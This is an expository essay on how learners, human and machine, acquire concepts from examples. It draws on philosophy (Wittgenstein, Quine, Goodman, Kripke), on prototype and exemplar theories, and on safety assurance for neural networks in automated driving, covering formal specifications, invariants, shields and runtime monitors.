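# Learning a concept from worked examples, and testing linguistic competence in learned systems

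## What a concept is and three ways to convey one

Teaching by example means showing a learner some things that fall under a concept, and usually some that do not, without stating a rule, which the teacher may not have. Children learn many of their first words this way. Engineers now build much software this way too. They collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. They use this method mostly when nobody can write a satisfactory rule. This creates a difficulty when the concept concerns safety, because somebody has to vouch for what the program has learned without a rule to check it against.

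Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views of concepts: as mental representations, as abilities, or as abstract objects that serve as the meanings of words. On the abilities view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Critics object that this view explains little about mental processes or about how people combine old concepts into an unlimited number of new thoughts. But it has a large advantage for someone who has to teach a concept and check the result, because they can observe an ability in what the learner does without knowing what goes on inside. This report's working definition of a concept is therefore a capacity to sort cases as falling under something or not, and to use that sorting in inference and action.

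Someone who has the concept "fruit" can correctly classify a rambutan the first time they see one. They can infer that it probably has a seed inside and will rot if left in the bowl. They can fetch a piece of fruit when asked, and correct a child who has brought a carrot instead. They also use the concept without being asked, for instance when they pack a lunch. A learner can have some of these abilities without the others, and each can be partial. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a child who has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never faced before, but who may succeed with positive numbers and fail with negative ones. Having a concept is a matter of degree, and a useful report on a learner would name the cases where it applies the concept correctly and the cases where it fails.

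### Stating, listing and pointing

An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet. Botanists define a fruit, roughly, as the ripened ovary of a flowering plant together with its seeds. Anyone can apply this definition to a plant they have never seen, but it includes cucumbers and pea pods, which cooks don't call fruit. A safety requirement such as "keep a safe distance from pedestrians" might become, with figures chosen only for illustration, "stay at least 1.5 metres away when passing a pedestrian at up to 30 km/h, and always be able to stop before reaching one". This rule covers streets that nobody has driven yet, but somebody must still decide whether the word "pedestrian" includes a man pushing a bicycle or a child on a scooter.

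An extensional definition lists every member of the category. A greengrocer can list the kinds of fruit on sale today, but nobody can list every safe distance, because the situations are endless and most of them have not happened.

An ostensive definition points to some examples and leaves the learner to generalise. The teacher holds up an apple, a plum and a banana and says that these are fruit, and so are things like them. For the vehicle, the examples are recordings of cars passing people on foot, each with the verdict "safe" or "unsafe". A case together with its verdict is an example judgement. This method is attractive because nobody has to put the concept into words. But the definition then depends entirely on how the learner understands "things like them", and Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that a learner can interpret any act of pointing in more than one way.

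Even a very large collection of examples defines a concept ostensively rather than extensionally. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how machine learning fits with ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It argues that a training set cannot replace a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of cases, because the training set is necessarily incomplete and may not even represent the possible inputs. The paper does not conclude that engineers should return to rules alone. It cites evidence that rules can only partly capture a human category such as "pedestrian", and that people need examples for the rest. If this is right, the requirement about safe distance also needs examples, however carefully it specifies the metres and speeds.

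### What examples can teach, on rival theories of concepts

How much a set of examples can teach depends on what there is to learn from it. The oldest view is that each concept has a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary (a thing must meet every one) and jointly sufficient (meeting them all is enough). The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) describes learning under this theory as categorisation in reverse, because the learner works from cases to conditions. A single genuine counterexample is enough to refute a wrong guess, and once the learner has the conditions, the examples are no longer needed. The theory's main weakness is that few successful definitions have been found. Philosophers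 long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963 and they have not agreed on a replacement since. Even the definition of "bachelor" is open to doubt, because it is unclear whether the Pope is one. Defenders can reply that definitions may exist and merely be hard to find, but that does not help a teacher who cannot find one.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who defines a game as moving objects about on a surface according to rules, and replies that this person seems to be thinking of board games, but there are others. He denies that games have any single defining characteristic. In a passage McGinn quotes in *Family Resemblance*, he suggests that games are related as the members of a family are, with likenesses of build, eye colour, gait and temperament that overlap and criss-cross. McGinn finds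 that Wittgenstein introduces the idea rather casually and explains it very little, and it does leave open how much resemblance is enough. But if it is roughly right about "game", there is no hidden rule for examples to reveal, and the teacher has to convey the range of things the word covers. A learner who has met only chess, draughts and backgammon has good reason to accept the board-game definition.

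Psychologists took up the thought in the 1970s. Eleanor Rosch and others found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others, and that these judgements of typicality go along with much else: people are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, such findings do not contradict the classical theory, which simply does nothing to explain them. The prototype theory does explain them. In the more popular of the two versions that Alberts describes, a person carries a summary of the category, in the form of a list of features with a weight on each. A new item gains the weight of every feature it has and loses the weight of every feature it lacks:

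score = (weights of features present) − (weights of features absent)

The item counts as a member if its score passes some threshold. Suppose the summary for "fruit" gives 3 to being sweet, 3 to having seeds, 2 to being eaten raw and 2 to growing on trees, with a threshold of 1. An apple scores 10. A strawberry loses 2 for not growing on a tree and scores 8 − 2 = 6, so it counts as a fruit but a less typical one. A tomato scores 5 − 5 = 0 and just misses the threshold. A lemon also scores 0, even though it is a fruit. If the teacher adds lemons to the examples, the learner can raise the weight on growing on trees from 2 to 4, which raises the lemon's score to 2 and lowers the tomato's to −2. On this theory, examples set the weights, and no single example is decisive. Typical examples should give the learner a usable summary quickly, but they need not be common ones. Chickens, as Alberts notes,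 are among the most common birds, but people do not rate them as very typical.

In the exemplar theory, a person's concept of a dog is the set of dogs that person remembers, some vividly and some dimly, rather than a summary of them. A new animal counts as a dog if, overall, it resembles those dogs more than it resembles remembered foxes or cats. Odd examples are therefore more useful to an exemplar learner than to a prototype learner. One remembered case of a person lying in the road can help with the next such case, whereas a summary of what pedestrians tend to look like would average it away. Mistaken labels are also harder to get rid of. Alberts objects that the theory does not explain how people classify their first exemplars, before they have anything to compare them with, or how they correct one they misclassified, such as a dolphin they took for a fish. The first gap matters less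 for a machine, because a person supplies the labels.

Prototypes and exemplars are both limited because they sort by resemblance. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus has most of the visible features of a pedestrian, and someone in a mascot costume has few of them, but any adult driver would know to brake for the person in the costume and not for the photograph. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conceptual pluralism, is that a concept has several kinds of structure for different jobs, with something like a prototype for fast sorting and something more like a small theory of the subject for considered judgement. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, since the typicality findings are solid but ratings and reaction times do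 not establish what makes a thing a member of the category. For teaching, this means that a learner can do well on quick sorting and still lack the part of the concept needed to judge cases like the photograph and the mascot.

### Learning in machines

The learned systems in question are mostly artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. To train a network to detect pedestrians, engineers assemble images with the correct label on each. The network produces an answer for every image, and a formula called the loss function turns the gap between answer and label into a measure of error, L. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

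new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The procedure repeats this until the errors on the training images are small.

Salay and Czarnecki refuse to count low error on the training images as verification, because reducing that error is the aim of training. The test is generalisation, meaning correct answers on cases that were not in the training set. Freiesleben points out that networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, in which case infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, including settings that do badly on other cases. The examples alone therefore cannot determine which setting a network learns. Whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than others that fit the same examples is called inductive bias. In a network, it comes partly from the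 arrangement of the units and the starting values of the weights. The resulting generalisation may not be the one the teacher had in mind. Freiesleben cites a network that can learn to separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He adds that better-chosen data can often prevent such mistakes, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses.

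A network's answer is typically a probability, and it can be less steady than a person's. A University of York article on safety assurance for machine learning describes how a classifier might give 83% for a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next, even though the two frames look the same to a human. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, addresses the hazard of a car failing to stop for someone at a crossing. A classifier whose answers change this much between similar frames has learned something about pedestrians, but its output is a poor basis for deciding when to brake.

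Users can also show a new pattern to a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, after its training is over. A user writes a few cases with verdicts into the prompt (the text the model receives) and adds a case without one, and the model supplies a verdict that continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt, whereas a concept acquired in training is available in every later conversation. It also works with a handful of examples where training may take many thousands, because the model can use what it has already learned in training. Wittgenstein's distinction between ostensive definition and ostensive teaching fits this difference rather well. When an adult points at a slab and says "slab" to a small child, he called it ostensive teaching, which he counted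 as part of training, and not ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what a thing's name is. Showing labelled images to an untrained network resembles the child's case. Examples in a prompt go to a system that already handles language, and it is an open question whether they convey a new concept or only indicate which existing one to use.

### Two questions

One question is whether a system trained on cases, or on example judgements about cases, learns a concept it can apply, including to cases unlike those it saw. The other is how to test whether such a system is competent in a language. The questions are related because a language is the standard example of something people master from examples without being able to state its rules. English speakers say "a big red ball" and reject "a red big ball", but few could state the rule of adjective order they are following. Noam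 Chomsky and his followers argued that children learn language from very limited evidence, and inferred that the human mind must bring language-specific dispositions to the task. The philosopher Fiona Cowie replied that every induction goes beyond its data, so the fact that language learning does too cannot by itself show that language is special.

The dispute is about what the learner brings to the examples, which is the problem of inductive bias applied to a child instead of a network. Linguists have also had to work out how to check what was learned. They infer from speakers' judgments about new sentences that speakers know rules they cannot state, and they distinguish this knowledge (competence) from what a speaker happens to produce on one occasion (performance). An engineer who wants to know whether a network has the concept of a safe distance is in much the same position, because there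 is no stated rule and the only evidence is the network's behaviour on new cases.

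## Stating a safety requirement in explicit rules

The most direct way to give a system a safety requirement is to write it down before any training begins. Engineers who build critical systems prefer to do this in a formal notation, one with an exact meaning, so that the question whether a given behaviour complies has a definite answer. Salay and Czarnecki put a formal specification in the following shape, where F is the function that turns an input I into an output:

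for every I: if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

The precondition, *pre*, describes the situations the requirement covers, and the postcondition, *post*, limits what the system may do in them. A specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for every legal input, and partial if it allows more than one for some legal inputs.

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, give an example for a network that steers a car and controls its speed:

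IF a vehicle is within 10 metres AND in front AND in the same lane, THEN acceleration ≤ 0

This rule is partial, because braking and coasting both satisfy it. It stands in for a Virginia law against following too closely, which the state's driving manual explains as a gap of two, three or four seconds. The researchers meant the rule to be weaker than the law, so that every breach of the rule would also breach the law. They chose 10 metres, which they took to be shorter than any gap the manual allows, and they forbade acceleration without requiring braking. But the rule is stricter than they intended at low speeds. A car at 18 km/h covers 10 metres in two seconds, so below that speed a driver can be closer than 10 metres and still keep a two-second gap. For example, a car that pulls away from a traffic light behind another car breaks the rule without tailgating. Readers can find this mistake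 by arithmetic, without testing a car, because the requirement is written down, and that is one reason to write it down.

### What a formal specification buys

A formal rule covers situations that nobody has recorded, so engineers can check a system against it before anyone drives the car. A verification program searches for an input that satisfies the precondition and leads to a forbidden output. Finding one proves that the system violates the rule. If the program proves that no such input exists, the system meets the requirement for every input the rule covers. This proof is hard to get for neural networks. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that such guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation.

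Written requirements also help trace responsibility. Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals into functional, technical and finally software requirements. A document called the safety case records these steps. After a crash, investigators can ask whether the analysts overlooked the hazard, whether someone wrote too weak a requirement, or whether the software violated a sound one. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) extends this tracing to the running system with a monitor that links safety goals to formal specifications, and those specifications to runtime verdicts and logs.

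Salay and Czarnecki examined how much the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 depend on having a specification and on people being able to interpret the software. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, but with software that people can understand, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification, but with software that people cannot interpret, as is usually the case with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods do. These figures do not measure how much each method contributes to safety, but they suggest that a specification is well worth having for a neural network, mainly because testers can use it to decide what to test for.

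Safety standards for road vehicles largely assume that somebody can state the safety requirement in explicit rules. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds no explicit mention of deep neural networks in ISO 26262 or in ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI in road vehicles directly, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this guidance assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person.

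### From "pedestrian" to pixels

Salay and Czarnecki give "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" as an example of a requirement that nobody can specify completely. They offer two partial conditions. An object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. An object is a pedestrian only if it is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. They rightly claim only that each condition is highly likely to hold, since a mannequin meets the first and a man on stilts fails the second. A person in a wheelchair, a person whose head is behind a signpost, a dog and a dustbin are all under 8 feet, but none visibly meets the first condition, so the rules don't determine whether any of them is a pedestrian.

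The condition about limbs looks precise once it is in logical notation. Leaving out the posture, it becomes:

Ped(I) holds if I contains an object with parts l, l′, t, a, a′, h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′), l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

The formula is hard to apply to a picture. A camera image of 900 by 256 pixels, the size in Mozumder and colleagues' driving tests, is a grid of 691,200 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. To evaluate the formula, a program must find some part of the grid for which Leg is true, so it needs a rule for legs. Suppose an engineer defines a leg as a thigh and a shin that meet at a knee. The program now needs rules for thighs, shins and knees, and a long coat hides all three. Suppose the engineer instead defines a shin as a narrow upright region between two roughly parallel edges. Lamp posts fit that definition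 too, and the program still needs a rule for edges, which shadows also produce. Each new definition either uses another everyday word that lacks a rule of its own, or uses pixels and gets many cases wrong.

Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, after the puzzle in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. The formula defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of four others. It can accurately express what a person means by the condition, but a machine can't use it to check whether the condition holds.

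The regress ends when a definition reaches something that an instrument can measure. For example, a laser scanner can measure height once a program has decided which points belong to one object. This makes the 8-foot condition usable, although it is much less informative than the condition about limbs.

For the rest, Salay and Czarnecki propose a looser standard for specifications. A specification should still represent a large, possibly infinite, set of instances and have a formally defined meaning. A person should be able to examine it and understand the limits of that set, and a program should be able to draw inferences from it. But it need not consist of logical formulas. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as an arrangement of parts that can shift relative to one another, and which a program can compare directly with an image. Engineers provide a rough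 starting model, and training on examples completes it. The specification itself therefore depends partly on examples. Salay and Czarnecki accept this because people can inspect the finished model and understand what it covers, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

They also want engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can and to add written requirements for the training data. Some useful partial rules avoid the word "leg" altogether. An invariant names a change g to the input that should leave the answer as it was:

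F(g(I)) = F(I)

A network that detects a pedestrian in an image should still do so if the image is shifted one pixel to the right or light snow is added. An engineer can test this requirement, called an invariant, without defining a pedestrian. But a network that never detects anyone would also satisfy it, so an invariant must be combined with examples or another rule.

### Learned terms in a written rule

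Mozumder and colleagues keep the if-then form and have a program learn from labelled images what the terms look like. They begin with a glossary of terms such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane", which a requirement may combine with "and", "or" and "not". A program then labels every training image with the terms that apply to it. For driving scenes, it finds these from a scene graph, a diagram of the objects and the relations between them. For some other images, the researchers ask an image question-answering model a yes-or-no question about each term. They then use the images that satisfy a precondition to adjust an image generator. The generator produces new images of the same kind of situation, and a short program checks whether the network's response to each one satisfies the postcondition.

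They tried this on 19 requirements for handwritten digits, photographs of faces, and simulated driving under Virginia's traffic code. According to classifiers they trained for the purpose, the generated pictures met the preconditions 91.9% of the time, though the average for driving was only 82.3%. The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The researchers put false alarms below 11.5% of all tests, but the share of failures that are false alarms can be much higher. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures, and all 30 had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the car had good reason not to accelerate. The false-alarm rate for this requirement was still only 11.3%, because most of the tests passed.

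The generator had not learned the distance properly. Its training images for "no vehicle within 10 metres" included some with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. When the researchers removed those and retrained it, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that picture also broke the precondition. A similar weakness appeared with faces, where the classifier for "wavy hair" was right only 70.8% of the time. The researchers checked ten disputed photographs and found that people had labelled the hair wrongly in four. The classifier learned what "wavy hair" means from those labels, so the term is less fixed than it looks in the written requirement.

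Examples also exposed a mistake in a rule that required the car to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network violated this rule very often, and the pictures showed red lights a long way down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres". The failures are then evidence of a fault in the wording at least as much as in the network, and somebody had to look at cases to discover it. In later work, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, 2026) keeps the requirement satisfied and varies other realistic features of the scene to find which ones change the network's behaviour when they should not.

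Sometimes a rule contains a term that the network doesn't output. A detector may output "obstacle" but not "eye", so nobody can directly check it against the rule that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) gets the missing term from the network's internal values. She attaches a small linear model to the output of one layer and trains only that model, on a few images with the eyes marked. If this model learns to detect eyes, the layer carries information about them, and the model's output can be used to check the rule. Schwalbe has also applied such methods to the safety argument that ISO 26262 requires.

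Schwalbe states the rules in fuzzy logic, where truth runs from 0 to 1. One common version gives "if A then B" the value min(1, 1 − A + B). Suppose the small model gives 0.9 for an eye and the detector gives 0.2 for an obstacle in the same place. The rule then scores 0.3, and a monitor can raise an alarm. Schwalbe reports that such checks uncovered a substantial number of errors at run time. However, they can miss errors that affect both models, because the small model depends on the same network as the detector. If darkness keeps a face from registering in that layer at all, both may give 0.1. The rule then scores 1, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the car is driving towards a person it has not detected.

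### Rules in training and shields on outputs

Rules can also shape what a network learns. Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, often does this by adding a penalty to the training error:

total error = error on the examples + λ × (1 − truth of the rule)

The number λ sets how heavily a violation counts. This is a soft constraint, because the network can accept some violations in return for better answers on the examples. A shield is stricter. Chiatti and colleagues describe it as a layer that gives zero probability to any output that may violate a constraint. Suppose the rule is "if there is a pedestrian, brake", and a network produces these invented probabilities:

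| Output | Before the shield | After the shield |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, brake | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| pedestrian, drive on | 0.20 | 0 |
| no pedestrian, brake | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| no pedestrian, drive on | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The shield removes the forbidden combination and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. The car can no longer report a pedestrian and drive on. But its most probable output is still "no pedestrian, drive on", and if someone is standing in the road, this output complies with the rule and kills them. The shield guarantees that the network's two outputs are consistent with the rule, but not that the network detects pedestrians correctly.

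Training under a rule can even hide such a mismatch. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa will get all the labels right and never break the rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, an unintended assignment of concepts that still leads to correct labels. The shortcut does no harm until another requirement uses one of the terms alone, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) propose to prevent shortcuts with a handful of labelled examples. Their networks learn to satisfy the rules while taking account of how closely each new input resembles those examples, and the researchers report that this works even with extremely little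 data. The remedy resembles the prototype theory of concepts in that a few good examples show what the terms apply to, while the rule specifies how the terms fit together.

### Rules that a program derives from cases

In inductive logic programming, the engineers supply the cases and a program produces the rule. They give it positive and negative examples, together with background knowledge in logical form, and it searches for a set of logical rules that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Suppose there are four recordings of a car passing someone on foot. In two the car is near and fast, and the label is "unsafe". In another it is near and slow, and in the last it is far away and fast, and both of these have the label "safe". The search might start from "every pass is unsafe", which wrongly includes the two safe ones. Adding the condition "near" excludes the distant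 car, and adding "fast" excludes the slow one:

unsafe(X) if near(X) and fast(X)

An engineer can read an explicit rule, notice that it ignores icy roads, and add a line, whereas nobody can edit a network's weights in this way. A theorem prover can verify the requirement against the finished program by assuming that the requirement is false and looking for a contradiction. Both the editing and the proof depend on someone having already described the recordings in terms such as "near" or "fast". That is easy for distance and speed, but grounding a term like "pedestrian" again requires labelled images. Schwalbe, with Johannes Rabold and Ute Schmid, has used small models trained on labelled images to find such terms inside a network, and inductive logic programming to build readable rules that approximate what the network does with them. Schwalbe reports that the rules closely match the network,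 but a proof about the rules does not carry over to cases where the two disagree.

Explanation-based generalisation needs only one example, because it begins with a theory that already contains the answer. Star (1987), in *Theory-Based Inductive Learning*, recounts the standard case, in which a program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. Suppose the theory includes the principle that x is safe on y if x weighs less than y, and that there is no scale for the box. The theory also includes the fact that weight is volume times density. The teacher presents one box, of 0.05 cubic metres and 100 kilograms per cubic metre, on a table that weighs 20 kilograms. The program proves that this is safe, since 0.05 × 100 = 5 and 5 is less than 20. It then drops the particular figures and keeps the structure of the proof:

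safe to stack x on y if volume(x) × density(x) < weight(y)

This rule uses only quantities that the program can obtain. It is correct if the theory is correct, and it contains nothing that was not already implicit in the theory. The usual explanation for why the program still needs an example is that the example shortens the search. Star adds that it supplies a context. A full theory might also mention glass and flat surfaces, but if the question is whether one cardboard box will crush another, those facts are irrelevant and the program leaves them out. I think this is right about explanation, but the omission matters for safety, because a rule that suits cardboard boxes may be dangerous in a warehouse full of glass.

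### When rules are enough

Rules are enough when people can list the dangerous states, instruments can detect them, and there is a safe action to fall back on. In *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2023) recalls computer-controlled chemical reactors of the 1970s. A separate safety authority wrote an "abort" program that recognised well-established dangerous states, overrode the ordinary control software and brought the reactor to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. Chambers calls the program primitive but very effective. This is one engineer's recollection, not a study, but it is plausible because a reactor is a closed system with a limited number of readings and can usually be switched off. Chambers was answering Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards expert at the French company Safran, who had written that current practice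 relies either on an exhaustive definition of the states that lead to losses or on a human in control. Nobody can exhaustively define those states for driving on an open road.

Salay and Czarnecki would therefore have engineers check, before training anything, whether ordinary programming could meet the requirement, and use programming if it could. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes this possible. "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers every pedestrian in that range, and a program can meet it using radar and laser scanners, without a concept of a person. A trained network can then run alongside the program to make the driving smoother, while the program prevents collisions. The 8-foot rule can also serve as a fallback. When the network detects a possible pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats anything shorter than 8 feet as a pedestrian.

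A safety requirement can use a measurable term and still fail because the term is the wrong one. Walking speed is easy to measure and most pedestrians keep to it, but *PCICF* (2025) mentions detection algorithms that ignore a skateboarder for moving faster than the pedestrians in their training data. The stricter requirement about obstacles is also not enough when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two things and has to identify which is a person. Words such as "harm", in the written constitutions that some developers use to train chatbots, are even harder to measure. Even for road vehicles, engineers are not expected to finish the rules in advance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI component's safety requirements partly from shortcomings found in operation.

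## What a set of examples leaves undecided

Engineers have to use examples where written rules don't cover a case, but a learner who gets every example right may still have a different concept from the teacher's. Philosophers have argued for this in several ways. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Willard Van Orman Quine asked how a learner can tell what the teacher is pointing at. Nelson Goodman asked which of the examples' shared properties will carry over to new cases. Wittgenstein, later in the same book, and Saul Kripke asked what makes one way of continuing from the examples correct and another a mistake. A teacher needs to know which of these problems she has, because more examples help with only some of them.

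### What the teacher pointed at

*Philosophical Investigations* opens with Augustine's account of how he learned to speak. As a child he watched which object the adults moved towards when they made a sound, and concluded that the sound was the object's name. Wittgenstein thinks this account suits nouns like "table" much better than other words. In his example, a shopkeeper receives a slip with the words "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five, taking an apple of that colour at each number. He uses each word differently, and only "apples" works much like a label.

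If a teacher points to two nuts and says "two", the learner may think "two" is the name of that group of nuts. He may also take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Pointing to two chairs and two dogs would soon correct the mistake about the nuts. The teacher could also say "this number is two", but then the learner must already understand "number", and any explanation of that word can be misunderstood too. Pointing works best when the learner already knows what kind of word to expect. "This is the king" tells someone how to use a chess piece only if he knows the rest of the game, or at least knows what a piece in a game is. Wittgenstein therefore objects that Augustine describes the child as if he had arrived in a foreign country already knowing another language.

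One reply is that the learner only has to notice whether the teacher is attending to the colour, the shape or the number. Wittgenstein asks what attending to the colour consists in. People sometimes cover an object's outline with a hand when they attend to its colour, or trace the outline with a finger when they attend to its shape, but not always. The learner's use of the word shows how he understood the definition, since he could have the same experiences as the teacher while they both look at a circle and still go on to use "circle" for something else.

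Quine's 1960 example is harder to deal with. A linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", and finds that speakers agree to "gavagai" exactly when a rabbit is in view. But the word might instead apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so seeing more rabbits will not show which reading is right. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but first he has to translate "the same", and Quine argued that the linguist could adjust this translation to suit any of the three readings. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right.

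Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the example also applies to trained detectors. A detector that has learned something like "pedestrian stage" will correctly report a pedestrian in every frame of a video. But it will treat the person in each frame as a new one, so it cannot be used to measure how fast anyone is walking. To find this fault, engineers have to test more than single frames, for example by having the detector count or track people across the video.

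Children manage in spite of these difficulties, partly through joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and the child keeps track of the adult's attention. This helps the child work out which object the adult means. In experiments in the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin had an adult name a toy while the child was looking at a different one. Children of about eighteen months tended to check which toy the adult was looking at and attach the word to that one. Children also tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape, which helps them decide what else the word applies to. A network that learns from labelled pictures has no speaker to watch. The network that told huskies from wolves by the snow had a label for each picture and nothing to show which part of the picture the label was about.

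### Which property carries over

Goodman's argument, published in 1955, assumes that everyone knows what the teacher is pointing at. He invented the word "grue", which needs a date; 1 January 2030 will do here:

x is grue if someone examines x before 2030 and x is green, or if nobody examines x before 2030 and x is blue

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations differ about an emerald first examined in 2031, which should be green according to the first and blue according to the second. Nobody expects it to be blue, and Goodman asked what justifies this preference, given that the examples don't.

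Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which words the speaker started with. "Grue" can seem artificial because its definition mentions a date. In reply to this objection, Goodman defined "bleen" as blue if someone examines the thing before 2030 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, since she would have to define it as grue if someone examines the thing before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Examining emeralds after 2030 will show whether they are green or grue under this definition, but not under one with a later date.

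Goodman's solution was for people to rely on words they have often used in successful predictions, such as "green", rather than words with no such record, such as "grue". The record explains why people prefer "green", but not why the preference should keep working. Quine proposed in 1969 that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection has shaped it, since animals that generalise badly tend to die young. This is a good explanation of why a teacher and a child agree on "green" without discussing "grue". But selection could only favour a sense of similarity that worked in past conditions, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to share that sense.

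Suppose every recording in a training set comes from daytime driving. "Brake for people" fits all the labels, and so does "brake for people by day and ignore them at night". A human driver would find the second rule as absurd as "grue". But a network receives numbers from a camera, and the numbers for a person at noon may have little in common with those for the same person in headlights, so the network could easily behave as if it followed the second rule. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system is trained on and those it handles later. Engineers can address it by adding recordings made at night, if they think to do so. When there are few possible cases, they can even count the rules that still fit, but no set of recordings covers every way in which future streets may differ.

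### What makes a continuation correct

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write number series in response to orders such as "+2". The teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the pupil continues beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He seems naturally to take the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", much as someone might naturally follow a pointing hand from the fingertip back to the wrist.

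So far this resembles grue, because all the exercises fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's. But Wittgenstein also asks what makes the teacher's continuation the right one. The teacher will say that she meant 1002 to follow 1000, though she had probably not thought about that step, or the one from 1866 to 1868. Wittgenstein accepts that she would have answered "1002" if asked earlier, but he rejects the idea that her act of meaning had somehow already taken every step. A formula does not remove the difficulty, because a pupil can misapply a formula too. If he needs a second rule to interpret the first, he will need a third to interpret the second.

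In a book of 1982, Kripke turned these remarks into an argument about addition. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2009) report his admission that the paradox is neither original to him nor present in that form in Wittgenstein. Kripke defines a function called quus, written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 40 + 12 and 40 ⊕ 12 are both 52, but 68 + 57 is 125, while 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (You have, but Kripke could have chosen a number larger than any you have added.) All your past sums then agree with both functions. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, so to be consistent with your past usage you should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. He challenges you to find a fact about yourself that proves him wrong.

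You might say that you learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic replies that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more. Or you might say that you were disposed to answer 125 all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems for this answer. First, your dispositions are finite, and some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die. Second, people make systematic errors, such as always forgetting to carry, and if dispositions fixed meaning, someone who did this would be correctly computing some other function. Third, what you mean by "plus" is supposed to determine what you should answer, not just what you will answer. Kripke also considers the view that meaning addition is a basic mental state with no further explanation, but finds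 such a state mysterious.

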